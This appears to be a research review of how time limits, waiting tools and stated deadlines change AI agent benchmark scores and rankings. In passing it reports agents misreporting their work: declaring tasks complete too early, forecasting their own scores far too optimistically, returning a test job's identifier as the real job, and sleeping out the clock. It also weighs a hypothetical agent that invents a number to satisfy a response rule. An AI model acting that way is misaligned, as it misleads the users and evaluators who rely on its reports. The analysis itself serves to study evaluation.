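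The alternative that uses the fewest resources is to stop the agent and restart it when the job is done. *TSAgent* saves its state to files after every submission, and a small separate program watches the queue and restarts the agent. In *Diamond Agent* (2026), two coding agents each submitted a job to a supercomputing centre, went inactive, and resumed when a service reported that the job had ended. Neither checked its job's status, whereas polling every five minutes would have taken 8 checks for one job and 17 for the other.

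Ending a turn while a computation runs only works if something will restart the agent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to forecast solar radiation in India. It started its forecasting models in the background, said it would check the results as soon as they were complete, asked what the user would like to focus on next, and ended its turn. There was no user, and the harness treated the end of the turn as the end of the run, killed the models and recorded a score of zero. The same behaviour would have been sensible in either of the systems that restart the agent, and it would also have satisfied the response rule.

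### Sleeping or waiting for a condition

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the method of waiting matters. It uses ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a code repository, with ten tasks for each. A typical task is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches 500 dollars. The site replays a script of events over ten minutes, and the agent reports by opening a contact form. The agent fails if it reports before the event has happened. Some tasks also require an action, such as applying for a job when a suitable one appears.

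Maldaner and colleagues compared two tools for waiting. "sleep" pauses the agent for a number of seconds chosen by the agent. "wait_for" takes a description of a condition, such as the arrival of a new email, and a maximum time. The tool checks the text of the page against an earlier copy once a second and calls the language model only when something has changed. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.4, they slowed the websites down so that tasks took up to 40 minutes.

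| GPT-5.4 | "sleep" | "wait_for" |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task, 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time, 40 minutes | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

On the longer tasks, the agent with "sleep" cost almost ten times as much and completed 13 fewer tasks out of 100. Most of its failures happened because it gave up before the event. In the ten-minute version, agents with "sleep" tended to pause for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so they made many more requests. Checking this often let them react slightly faster.

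On ten-minute tasks that required an action, GPT-5.4 did worse when it waited for a condition, succeeding 50% of the time with "wait_for" and 60% with "sleep". Some of these tasks depend on information that appears only after the agent opens a message or a job advertisement, so a tool that monitors one page will miss it. Monitoring only a solver's log can cause the same problem if the important information is in another file.

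In 20 of the 100 tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it never reports. On the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 passed 95% of these tasks with "wait_for" but 70% with "sleep". In some of the failures, it recognised that the condition had not been met but still ended the task with a message that it had checked and found nothing, much as an agent running a simulation might end its task by replying that the simulation is still running.

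An agent can easily pass these 20 tasks for the wrong reason. GPT-4o with "sleep" passed all of them but succeeded on only 46% of the benchmark as a whole, and an agent that never reported anything would also pass all 20. The tasks also reward waiting indefinitely, but on a real cluster an agent should sometimes give up because a job has crashed or requests a machine that does not exist. SentinelBench has no tasks in which stopping early is the right decision.

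### The identifier of the wrong job

An agent can also wait properly for the wrong job. *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, the cluster study in which agents return a job identifier as a receipt, used 432 differently worded prompts that all asked for the same LAMMPS simulation on 320 processor cores across five machines. The evaluators looked up each job, waited for it to end and read its log instead of relying on the receipts. They found that 423 of the 432 simulations (97.9%) had completed.

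Three of the nine failures had a mistyped command. In the other six, the agent had asked for only 5 or 64 cores on a single machine, and the job timed out. Sochat and Milroy, who also ran this study, think the agent had trouble with its first submission, started a smaller job as a test, and then returned the test job's identifier. The required ten-second check of the log could not catch the mistake, because a job on a fifth of the cores starts normally but runs too slowly to finish in time.

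How often this happened is uncertain, because the paper explains the nine failures differently elsewhere, attributing seven to job exceptions or to the scheduler losing contact with the job, and only two to the agent. Under either explanation, a grader that accepted any valid identifier of a running job would probably have counted some of these runs as successes.

### A 25-minute simulation in a ten-minute run

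Suppose a scientist asks for a number that takes a 25-minute simulation to compute. Each tool call can last at most two minutes, and the agent's whole run at most ten. The simulation starts as soon as the run does, and the harness moves it to the background after two minutes. Four agents handle the request differently.

| What the agent does | What it has sent by minute 10 | Under the response rule | What the scientist has at minute 30 |
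|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the simulation | nothing | failure | the output files, if the job outlived the run |
| Replies "submitted" | a job identifier | success | the output files, if the job outlived the run |
| Coarsens the simulation to finish early | a less accurate number | success | a less accurate number |
| Guesses | an invented number | success | an invented number |

Only the agent that waits fails. It started the same simulation as the agent that replied "submitted", and the scientist gets the same files from both, though the identifier makes them easier to find. The waiting agent could have passed by sending any sentence in the tenth minute.

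Whether the simulation continues after the run ends depends on where it is running. On a shared cluster, it normally will. In a temporary test environment, the harness is likely to kill it, as it did with the solar forecasts, and "submitted" then refers to a job that will never produce a result. If the harness kills commands at the tool-call limit, the simulation would not reach minute three, and an agent that kept restarting it in the foreground would compute the same first two minutes five times.

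The agent that coarsens the simulation is the hardest to judge. Suppose the simulation divides space into a three-dimensional grid and needs shorter time steps for smaller cells. Doubling the cell width leaves an eighth of the cells and half the time steps, so the simulation runs 16 times faster and finishes in 94 seconds, just inside the tool-call limit. If the error grows with the square of the cell width, as is common, it becomes four times as large. An agent that ran the simulation in the background could aim for eight minutes instead. The cells would then be only a third wider, and the error would grow by a factor of about 1.8. In this case the tool-call limit, which the evaluator may never have thought about, reduces accuracy more than the run limit does.

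A coarse result can be what the scientist needs, provided the agent discloses the change. Sometimes the agent makes the change for a mistaken reason. In Fei and colleagues' study, an agent was restoring damaged images with a strong existing model when the model stalled for two minutes. The agent decided that such models did not work on its hardware and delivered weaker ones it had trained itself. The real cause, recorded in the agent's own log, was that processes it had killed earlier were still blocking the graphics processor.

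If the evaluation checked the number instead of the response, the "submitted" reply would fail, and so would the guess, unless it was lucky. The agent that waits would still fail, because no agent can finish a 25-minute simulation in ten minutes. With a run limit of thirty minutes, that agent could deliver the right number with time to spare, as long as it did not check on the simulation too often. Checking every ten seconds would use up a limit of 150 steps in exactly 25 minutes.

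## How much does the time limit change scores and rankings?

On a single task such as the 25-minute simulation, the limit determines whether any agent can succeed. A benchmark mixes tasks that take different amounts of time, so its score rises gradually as the limit grows. Suppose an evaluator ran the same agent on the same tasks under many limits and plotted the share of correct runs against the limit. In the earlier notation, the curve's height at limit L is P(C and T ≤ L). If the limit stops runs but doesn't otherwise affect them, the curve never falls, because an answer that arrives within ten minutes also arrives within an hour. The curve levels off at the share of runs that would end correctly with unlimited time.

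### One limit gives one point on the curve

A benchmark with a single time limit measures one point on each agent's curve of score against time, and the ranking reverses where two curves cross. Suppose a fast agent can solve 60% of the tasks, taking five minutes on average for each of those, and a slow agent can solve 90%, taking twenty. If the solution times follow an exponential distribution, the scores are as follows:

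| Limit L | Fast agent, 0.6 × (1 − e^(−L/5)) | Slow agent, 0.9 × (1 − e^(−L/20)) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 38% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 52% | 35% |
| 21 minutes | 59% | 59% |
| 60 minutes | 60% | 86% |

Both rankings are correct. The fast agent is better for someone who needs an answer within ten minutes, and the slow one is better for someone who can leave a job running over lunch. But the ten-minute ranking doesn't show what the agents can do when given more time.

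An evaluator with results at only one time limit can still calculate the most that a longer limit could add to an agent's score. If the limit only cuts runs off, a longer one could change only the runs that timed out. An agent that passes 60% of its runs and times out on 20% could gain at most 20 percentage points, while one that times out on 2% could gain at most 2. This calculation fails if agents work differently when they know they have more time, as Cole and colleagues found they sometimes do.

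### Gaps that more time closes

The largest test of longer limits used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For *Benchmarks as Software*, published in November 2026, researchers at Stanford and Cornell repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, released the result as version 2.1, and tested 19 agents on it. At the normal limits, more than half of the failed runs ended in timeouts. The share ranged from 18% for Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the harness. They also leave out about 27% of all runs, which the researchers excluded as infrastructure failures.

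The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the normal limit, so a task with a 15-minute limit could run for up to eight hours. Agents could still stop when they finished.

At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's common baseline. That gap is as large as many differences between models. With the longest limits, most of it disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

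So the models could do most of these tasks in either harness but took longer in Terminus 2. This may be partly because agents in Terminus 2 have to guess how long to wait for each command, but the experiment did not test this. Codex mostly makes GPT-5.4 faster, though someone who read only the normal scores might have concluded that it makes the model much more capable. The 20-point difference still matters to a user with a short deadline.

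The remaining 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini may be random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Differences of 20 or 30 points are far outside that range.

The Terminal-Bench researchers also drew curves for six agents, showing coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. These curves are therefore higher than curves for single runs would be. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached high coverage in much less time than the others. GPT-5.4 eventually reached high coverage too, but needed more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GLM-5.1 ran in the Claude Code harness and the other five models in Terminus 2, so some of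 GLM-5.1's speed may be due to the harness.

On the repaired benchmark, GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks than before and overtook GPT-5.4, whose coverage barely changed.

### Failures that more time does not fix

Even with 32 times the normal limit, success rates levelled off below 100%. Few runs still timed out, except with the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures came from agents stopping on their own with the wrong result. An agent that misreads a requirement and declares itself finished after twenty minutes will do the same under an eight-hour limit. More time helps agents that are slow or that use it to check their work.

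A task that one agent never solved was not necessarily impossible. Together, the agents tested solved each of the 28 repaired tasks at least once at the normal limits, although their pass rate on one was only 1.7%.

Some tasks had stayed unsolved in version 2.0 because the grader was wrong. One task called for a single file that works as both C and Python. Agents passed 5% of runs before the researchers repaired the tests and 80% afterwards. On another task, which involved finding cells in images, the pass rate rose from 0% to 53% after changes to the instructions and tests. Before the repairs, curves for these tasks would have levelled off near zero, and an evaluator might have blamed the agents.

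### Last at 25 minutes, first at two hours

More time can also reverse a ranking. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo et al., 2026) tests whether agents can repair damaged neural networks by editing the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Each network has two or three planted bugs. The score, called recovery, is the share of the lost performance that the agent restores. If the bugs cut a network's accuracy from 80% to 20% and the agent raises it to 50%, the agent has restored 30 of the 60 lost percentage points, so the recovery is 50%.

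The normal limit is 25 minutes. Faro and colleagues also tested three models with limits of 5 minutes and 2 hours. The table shows the mean recovery and, in brackets, how many of 18 runs recovered at least 75%.

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% (2) | 25% (2) | 83% (12) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% (2) | 50% (4) | 65% (8) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% (1) | 27% (2) | 58% (7) |

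Neon came last under the two shorter limits and first under the longest. The design of the problems helps explain the late jump. The bugs mask one another, so repairing only one recovers less than 20% of the loss, and agents often undid a correct repair because the score had not changed. A run that has done half the work may therefore still score close to zero. On tasks like these, the score can stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, so a short trial is a poor guide to the result of a long one.

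Each cell of the table covers 18 runs, two on each of nine of the benchmark's 42 problems. Neon's rise from 2 successful runs to 12 is unlikely to be luck, since a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 500 such comparisons if the extra time made no difference. Its lead over Sol at two hours, 12 runs to 8, is much weaker evidence of a real difference, since two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Both calculations treat the 18 runs in each cell as independent, which makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

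Faro and colleagues picked the nine problems from those on which the models' scores had differed least. On all 42 problems at 25 minutes, Neon recovered 28% and Opus 16%, but Opus was slightly ahead on the nine.

The longest runs also allowed more forward passes, in which an agent runs the network on a batch of inputs to learn about it. The cap rose from 50 in the 25-minute runs to 1,000 in the two-hour runs. Faro and colleagues argue that the cap did not hold the agents back. That is convincing for the 25-minute runs, in which Neon typically used only 14 passes. But in the two-hour runs it typically used 93, so many of those runs would have run out of passes under the old cap. The 83% is therefore the result of both more time and more passes.

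Opus is an odd case because it typically stopped on its own after about 18 minutes, before reaching the 25-minute limit. With a two-hour limit, it worked for a median of 78 minutes and recovered twice as much. A curve calculated from its longer runs would not have shown this, because the limit apparently changed when Opus stopped.

### Slower models under a one-minute limit

Companies that build chat assistants often want an answer within about a minute, which leaves little time for an agent that works in many steps. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 251 finance requests, such as looking up how much a customer owes on a given date. Agents had 60 seconds for account look-ups and questions about public companies, and 300 seconds for longer company reports. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

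They then compared these limits with a uniform 300 seconds for three general-purpose models. On account look-ups, accuracy was lower with 60 seconds than with 300, by 0.26 for GPT-5.5 and by 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. Claude Opus 4.7, which is larger and slower, was more accurate than Haiku with 300 seconds but less accurate with 60. Haiku must have scored about 0.64 with 300 seconds, and Opus scored higher than that, so Opus lost at least 0.37.

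| Accuracy on account look-ups | 60 seconds, main results | 60 seconds, time comparison | 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.27 | above 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 0.64 |

The direction makes sense because Opus was slower than Haiku, even though it made fewer tool calls (typically six per question, compared with nine or ten for Haiku). When the models had plenty of time, the slowest tenth of look-ups took Haiku more than 66 seconds and Opus more than 108.

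The reversal is less certain, because Opus comfortably beats Haiku in the paper's main results, which also used a 60-second limit. The two sets of 60-second results may differ because of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it acts. Pauli and colleagues write in the text that they raised the effort for the 300-second runs, but according to a figure caption, all runs in the comparison used the default. If the caption is right, Opus probably fell to 0.27 because it reasoned for longer than a one-minute limit allows. If the text is right, the 300-second runs changed both time and effort, and Opus should have had the same score in both sets of 60-second runs.

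Faro and colleagues also found that more thinking can hurt performance under a time limit, though the evidence was less clear. With 25 minutes for each of the 42 problems, Neon recovered 37% on average at medium effort and 28% at its highest effort. But it recovered at least 75% in slightly more runs at the highest effort, 24 out of 84 compared with 22 at medium.

The six people who wrote FORCE-Bench all work at Microsoft and have an interest in the result. Its main finding is that Microsoft's Finance Agent beat the three general-purpose models, with an overall score of 0.80 against 0.55 to 0.67. Microsoft developed the agent alongside the benchmark, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The Finance Agent was not included in the 300-second comparison, but its lead over the other models shrank on most measures when they had more time.

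The results by type of task are consistent with this. On company reports, all the systems had 300 seconds and rarely needed two minutes. The Finance Agent had a clear lead there only on depth, and it was worst at giving current, dated figures. On questions about public companies, the limit was 60 seconds and the other models could need three minutes. There, the Finance Agent led on every measure. These tasks differ in other ways, so the limit may explain only part of the difference. A one-minute limit is reasonable for a chat assistant, but it favours a product designed to answer within a minute.

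### How much work fits into ten minutes

The time a run takes depends on the agent's choices, but also on how fast the provider's servers produce the model's text, how fast the evaluator's machines carry out the commands, and how long the agent waits for either. Suppose an agent has to write 30,000 tokens and run a simulation that takes 6 minutes. If the provider delivers 100 tokens per second, the writing takes 5 minutes and the whole run takes 11. If the provider is half as fast, the run takes 16 minutes, and if the evaluator's machines are half as fast instead, it takes 17. With a 12-minute limit, the same agent passes in the first case and fails in the other two.

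*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known security flaw in a software library affects a project that uses it. Each of nine models had ten minutes per case, and provider speed affected the results. MiniMax-M2.7 typically needed only 91 seconds, one of the shortest times, yet 12% of its runs timed out. Shi and colleagues traced most of these timeouts to slow responses from the provider. Timeouts counted as failures, and MiniMax had the lowest accuracy of the nine, 71%. It was right in about 81% of the runs it finished, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no timeouts. Kimi K2.6 timed out in 3% of its runs, but mostly because it spent a long time analysing large projects, which is a fairer reason to lose points.

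Faro and colleagues avoid part of the problem by pausing the clock during each forward pass, so a slow processor makes the evaluation take longer without using any more of the agent's time limit.

Unlike a lack of speed, a lack of memory usually crashes a process, and the agent may lose its work or have to start again. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the set-up with the most resources scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the one with the least, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The leading models' scores on such benchmarks often differ by less than that.

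A third-party summary with the same title, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, also reports how often infrastructure errors spoiled runs. The rate was 5.8% when tasks could use only their allotted resources, 2.1% with three times the allotment, and 0.5% with no cap.

Scores did not follow the error rate closely. Between the strict setting and three times the allotment, errors fell by 3.7 points but scores changed no more than chance would explain, so many of the runs that no longer crashed probably failed anyway. Much of the six-point gain therefore seems to have come from removing the cap, although errors then fell by only another 1.6 points, possibly because agents with more memory can use methods that would not have fitted before. If so, the equipment affects what an agent can do as well as how often it crashes.

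Defects in the test environment can change scores by a similar amount. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, Z.ai raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% just by repairing the environments. One repair added a package whose absence had crashed the agent. Another limited the processor cores visible to one task, because with more cores the task ran more steps in parallel and exhausted its memory.

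### Benchmarks where few runs reach the limit

Other benchmarks have limits that hardly any run reaches. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, ranging from about 1% for lightweight harnesses to 5.7% for a harness called OpenClaw. The timed-out runs scored 12.5 points lower on average than the others. The overall mean would have risen by half a point if more time had closed that gap, and by three points if every timed-out run had earned full marks.

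In VEX-Bench, 98.2% of runs finished within the ten-minute limit, and none of the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic timed out. Terminal-Bench moved to a flat limit of eight hours in version 4.0, which the strongest models also rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, still sometimes reaches it.

These figures show that a limit can be long enough not to matter much, but they apply only to that limit and those agents. In VEX-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost equally accurate, at about 82%, but GPT-5.4 mini typically took 176 seconds, while Sonnet finished nine runs out of ten within 177. A three-minute limit would have stopped nearly half of GPT-5.4 mini's runs but only about a tenth of Sonnet's. The two models look equal because Shi and colleagues let them run until extra time would have raised neither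 model's accuracy much.

*Agents' Last Exam* reports a similar pair of agents, both running GPT-5.5. Codex came first with an overall pass rate of 24%, and ALE-Claw, a simple harness that Sun and colleagues wrote, came second with 23%. On the 67 easiest tasks, Codex took 154 hours in total, or about 2.3 hours per task, and ALE-Claw took 20 hours, or about 18 minutes per task. A one-hour limit would probably have put ALE-Claw well ahead.

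### Why timed-out runs score lower

Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the lower scores of the timed-out runs in *Agents' Last Exam* don't show how much the limit reduced scores. Suppose an agent makes 90 runs on ordinary tasks and 10 on very hard ones, and succeeds in 40% of the ordinary runs and 10% of the hard ones no matter how long it has. If the ordinary runs finish within an hour and the hard ones are all still going after five, a five-hour limit will stop only the hard runs. The timed-out runs will then score far below the rest, even though a longer limit would not improve their scores.

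The time limit could also be the only reason the timed-out runs failed, if the agent was minutes from the right answer in each one. Both cases can produce the same average scores, so the evaluator has to rerun the same tasks with more time to tell which one occurred.

Both kinds of timeout occurred in the Terminal-Bench experiment. At the normal limits in Terminus 2, GPT-5.4 mini and the small Qwen 3.5 9B both timed out more often than they gave wrong answers. With 32 times as much time, GPT-5.4 mini made up most of its 30-point deficit to Codex. The small Qwen models also improved, but they levelled off at a lower score, and some of their runs still timed out.

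## Does telling an agent its deadline change how it works?

A harness can stop an agent when its time is up, but the agent can also plan around the limit if its instructions state it. Cutting recorded runs short to estimate scores at shorter limits captures only the first effect. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing tools that search code for faults, used this method with cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes. The success rate rose from 7% at 10 minutes to 26% at 30 and 32% at 50. Agents that knew they had only 10 minutes might have scored differently.

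### Six models at eight limits

Cole and colleagues tested how agents respond to shorter time limits. Their benchmark, OWE-Bench, has 26 tasks from software engineering, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing, such as designing an electric aircraft or forecasting storm surges. Each task has a limit of 4 to 18 hours and no point at which the work counts as finished. A score of 0% means the agent did no better than its starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. The grader uses cases the agent never sees.

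Six models ran at eight time limits, from the full time down to 1/128 of it, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full time | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 95–106% |
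| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 41.2% | 95–106% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 56–94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 74–103% |

The GPT models worked up to every limit, and slightly past the shortest ones because the harness checked the clock only between turns. The Claude models stopped on their own after using a fairly constant share of the time allowed. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Fable drew level at a quarter and led by 10 points at the full limit. Each doubling of the time added roughly 5 points for the GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain from each doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

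The harness cut off 1% of Opus's runs at the shortest limit and none at any longer one, yet Opus's score fell from 41.6% to 2.3% as the limit shrank. Raising the limit from half the full time to the full time added 10 points, but an evaluator who had tested Opus only at half would have seen no timed-out runs and might have concluded that more time could not help.

The models also spent their time differently. At the shorter limits, a typical GPT run spent at least 93% of its time generating text, because the agent started slow commands in the background and kept working while they ran. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

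### Eight hours instead of four

To isolate the effect of the stated deadline, Cole and colleagues gave Opus the same task with different limits, many times over.

| Model and task | Stated limit | Average hours worked | Change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 8 hours instead of 4 | 2.5 instead of 1.2 | +14.3 points (8.2 to 20.7) |
| Opus 5.5, aircraft design | 16 hours instead of 8 | 8.9 instead of 2.5 | +10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3) |
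| Opus 5.5, storm-surge forecasting | 8 hours instead of 4 | 3.4 instead of 2.3 | +7.1 points (3.6 to 10.5) |
| GLM-5.3, aircraft design | 16 hours instead of 8 | 1.6 in both cases | none |

No run in these comparisons reached its limit. Each task had 48 runs with an eight-hour limit, and 38 of those on aircraft design and 40 on storm surge finished within four hours, the shorter limit. The few longer runs are unlikely to explain the gains. If only the ten aircraft runs that went past four hours had benefited, they would have had to score about 69 points more than the four-hour runs, which is close to the ceiling for that task. Only one of the 112 aircraft designs on the main leaderboard reached that ceiling.

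The aircraft runs also show how the deadline affected Opus's work. The agent is allowed twelve test flights in a private simulator. Opus always used all twelve and submitted its design soon afterwards, often with hours to spare. In one run it explained that it had "about three hours left but no flight tests remaining". With a four-hour deadline, it made the last flight after a median of 51 minutes, and with eight hours, after 79 minutes. With sixteen hours, it left about four times as long between flights as with eight. Opus therefore spent more time improving the design between tests when the deadline was longer, although it never came close to needing all the time available.

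GLM-5.3 made its twelve flights at the same pace under both limits. This is good evidence that some models do not plan around the deadline, but weaker evidence about how much extra time helps, because GLM's designs scored worse on average than its starting design. There were also only 24 GLM runs at each limit.

### When cutting a recorded run short works

On the aircraft task, cutting Opus's eight-hour runs off at four hours would have left most of them unchanged and predicted a score well above what Opus achieved when told it had four hours. Cutting the sixteen-hour runs off at four hours would probably have predicted too low a score, since Opus spread its flights over roughly the first five or six hours. Cutting longer runs short can therefore overestimate or underestimate how an agent would score with a shorter deadline, depending on how it paces itself.

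Truncation worked much better on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and rearranging a program so that it loads less memory at startup. On both, the final result of a run with half the time was about as good as a snapshot taken halfway through a full run. The difference was 1 point, with an interval from 4 points worse to 2 points better. Cole and colleagues chose this comparison after they had seen the data, so it is only suggestive. It is consistent with agents doing much the same things in the same order on those tasks and just stopping sooner when they have less time.

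In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of 665 recorded runs from AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, to work out when a harness should restart an agent. They similarly assumed that agents would behave the same if told a shorter limit, and defended this by noting that agents checked the clock in only 10% of the runs. GLM's behaviour supports their assumption. But an agent can plan around a limit in its instructions without checking the clock often, and on several OWE-Bench tasks Opus read its deadline in the first step or two.

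### One long run or two short ones

Halving the time limit lets an evaluator or user run the agent twice in the same total time and keep the better result. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length attempt with two half-length attempts on five tasks, using Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol, over 1,440 runs. Each half-length attempt started from scratch, and they submitted whichever result scored better on the example cases the agent could see.

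The single long run scored 5.7 points higher (interval 4.2 to 7.2) than the run chosen from two half-length attempts. One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full one, and choosing the better of two reduced that gap by only 4.0 points. Even if the better attempt were always chosen correctly, two short runs would score 3.4 points below the long run. They tied with the long run on two tasks, the memory-layout task and filling cloud gaps in satellite images, and beat it on none.

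Both models scored lower when their time limit was halved, but for different reasons. Sol used nearly all of the limit in most of its runs, so a shorter one left it with less time to work, whether or not it planned ahead. Opus submitted its own final result in all 720 of its runs, yet halving the limit lowered its score by 11 points, so an agent that finishes with time left can still do worse under a shorter limit.

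### Stopping on a mistaken judgement

An agent that stops early has in effect decided that more work isn't worth it. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two thirds of AutoLab runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of the available time. In most of these runs, the agent finished by claiming that the work was complete, and it mentioned the time in only 3%. Zheng and colleagues compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at the same moment but kept going. The runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points by the deadline.

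Early stopping also affects how models compare. Of the seven models in that study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the least per hour of allowed time but the most per hour they worked. A score at a fixed time limit depends on both how well a model works and how long it works before stopping.

Agents can use their time poorly even when they can check how much is left. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents could check the remaining time at any point. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

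Agents also tend to overestimate their own work. Cole and colleagues had each of 14 models read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on the hidden cases. All 14 were too optimistic, by 21 points on average (interval 18 to 25). The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time but did so in only 55% of runs.

Much of this optimism came from the difference between the example cases and the hidden ones. Where Cole and colleagues could score both, the final work scored 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases, while the agents expected a gap of only 5.5. The agents were much better at comparing their own versions with each other. On average, the version an agent submitted scored less than 2 points below the best one it produced during the run.

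This makes it easy for an agent to stop too soon. On a task that involved compressing a record of database changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain, but it hadn't tested its work on larger, unfamiliar data. Extra time doesn't always help, though. When Cole and colleagues gave finished results from the concrete and memory-layout tasks to a new run for one more hour, the score rose by only half a point, and the interval ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.

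### Asking an agent to work for an hour

A deadline sets the latest time an agent may finish. A user can also ask an agent to keep working for a set time, which tests more directly whether it can control how long it takes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and replaced their usual limits with an instruction to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times with different durations, from about a minute to 60 hours. The harness stopped a run only at twice the longest duration requested for that task, and the agent did not know about this cutoff.

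| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical deviation | Change in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times as long |

With a deviation of 2.9, a run asked to last one hour typically lasted about three hours or about twenty minutes. Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. The model mattered more than the harness, since Fable remained much less responsive than Astra when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks.

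Fable's poor result seems to conflict with OWE-Bench, where a slightly newer version used a steady share of every time limit. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. When asked to work sixteen times as long, Fable 5.1 worked about eight times as long on open-ended tasks, such as optimising a program, but only about 1.6 times as long on the other benchmarks. All the OWE-Bench tasks are open-ended, whereas a quarter of the AgentTime tasks are multiple-choice questions, which give an agent little to do once it has an answer.

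An agent can also use all its allotted time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra used tools on a practical task and finished on time. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it had apparently finished the task and then slept until the time was up. An evaluator who measured effort by elapsed time would count that sleep as work.

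The extra time often made no difference to the score. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but scores were the same at both for about 63% of tasks and improved for only about a quarter. Some of the improvements were large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Agents were less accurate at predicting how long a task would take than Astra was at filling a requested time. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra, 3.8 for Sol and 2.6 for Fable, and most were too long. Estimating how long a finished run had taken was easier because the record of a run usually contains timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, the typical error rose to a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra and 5.4 for Sol.

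### What this means for slow jobs

Agents sometimes misjudge how long a job has been running. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* describes four cases in which an agent stopped a training job because it believed the job had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agent had mistaken total processor time for elapsed time. A program that keeps 32 processor cores busy uses 32 minutes of processor time every minute, so a job that has barely started can look as if it has been stuck for hours.

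Forecasting errors could do similar damage before a job starts, though this is an inference, because AgentTime measured forecasts for whole tasks, not single simulations. Suppose an agent has 40 minutes left and needs a simulation that takes 25. If it overestimates the run time by a factor of 2.9, it expects the simulation to take over an hour and may replace it with a cruder one. If it underestimates by the same factor, it expects the simulation to take less than nine minutes, so it might spend 25 minutes on preparation and start the simulation with only 15 left.

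How early an agent tends to stop could also matter. Opus used 60% to 75% of its limit on average in OWE-Bench. If it did the same with a thirty-minute limit, it would stop after 18 to 22 minutes, before a 25-minute simulation had finished. It might well wait if it knew a result was coming, but no experiment has tested this.

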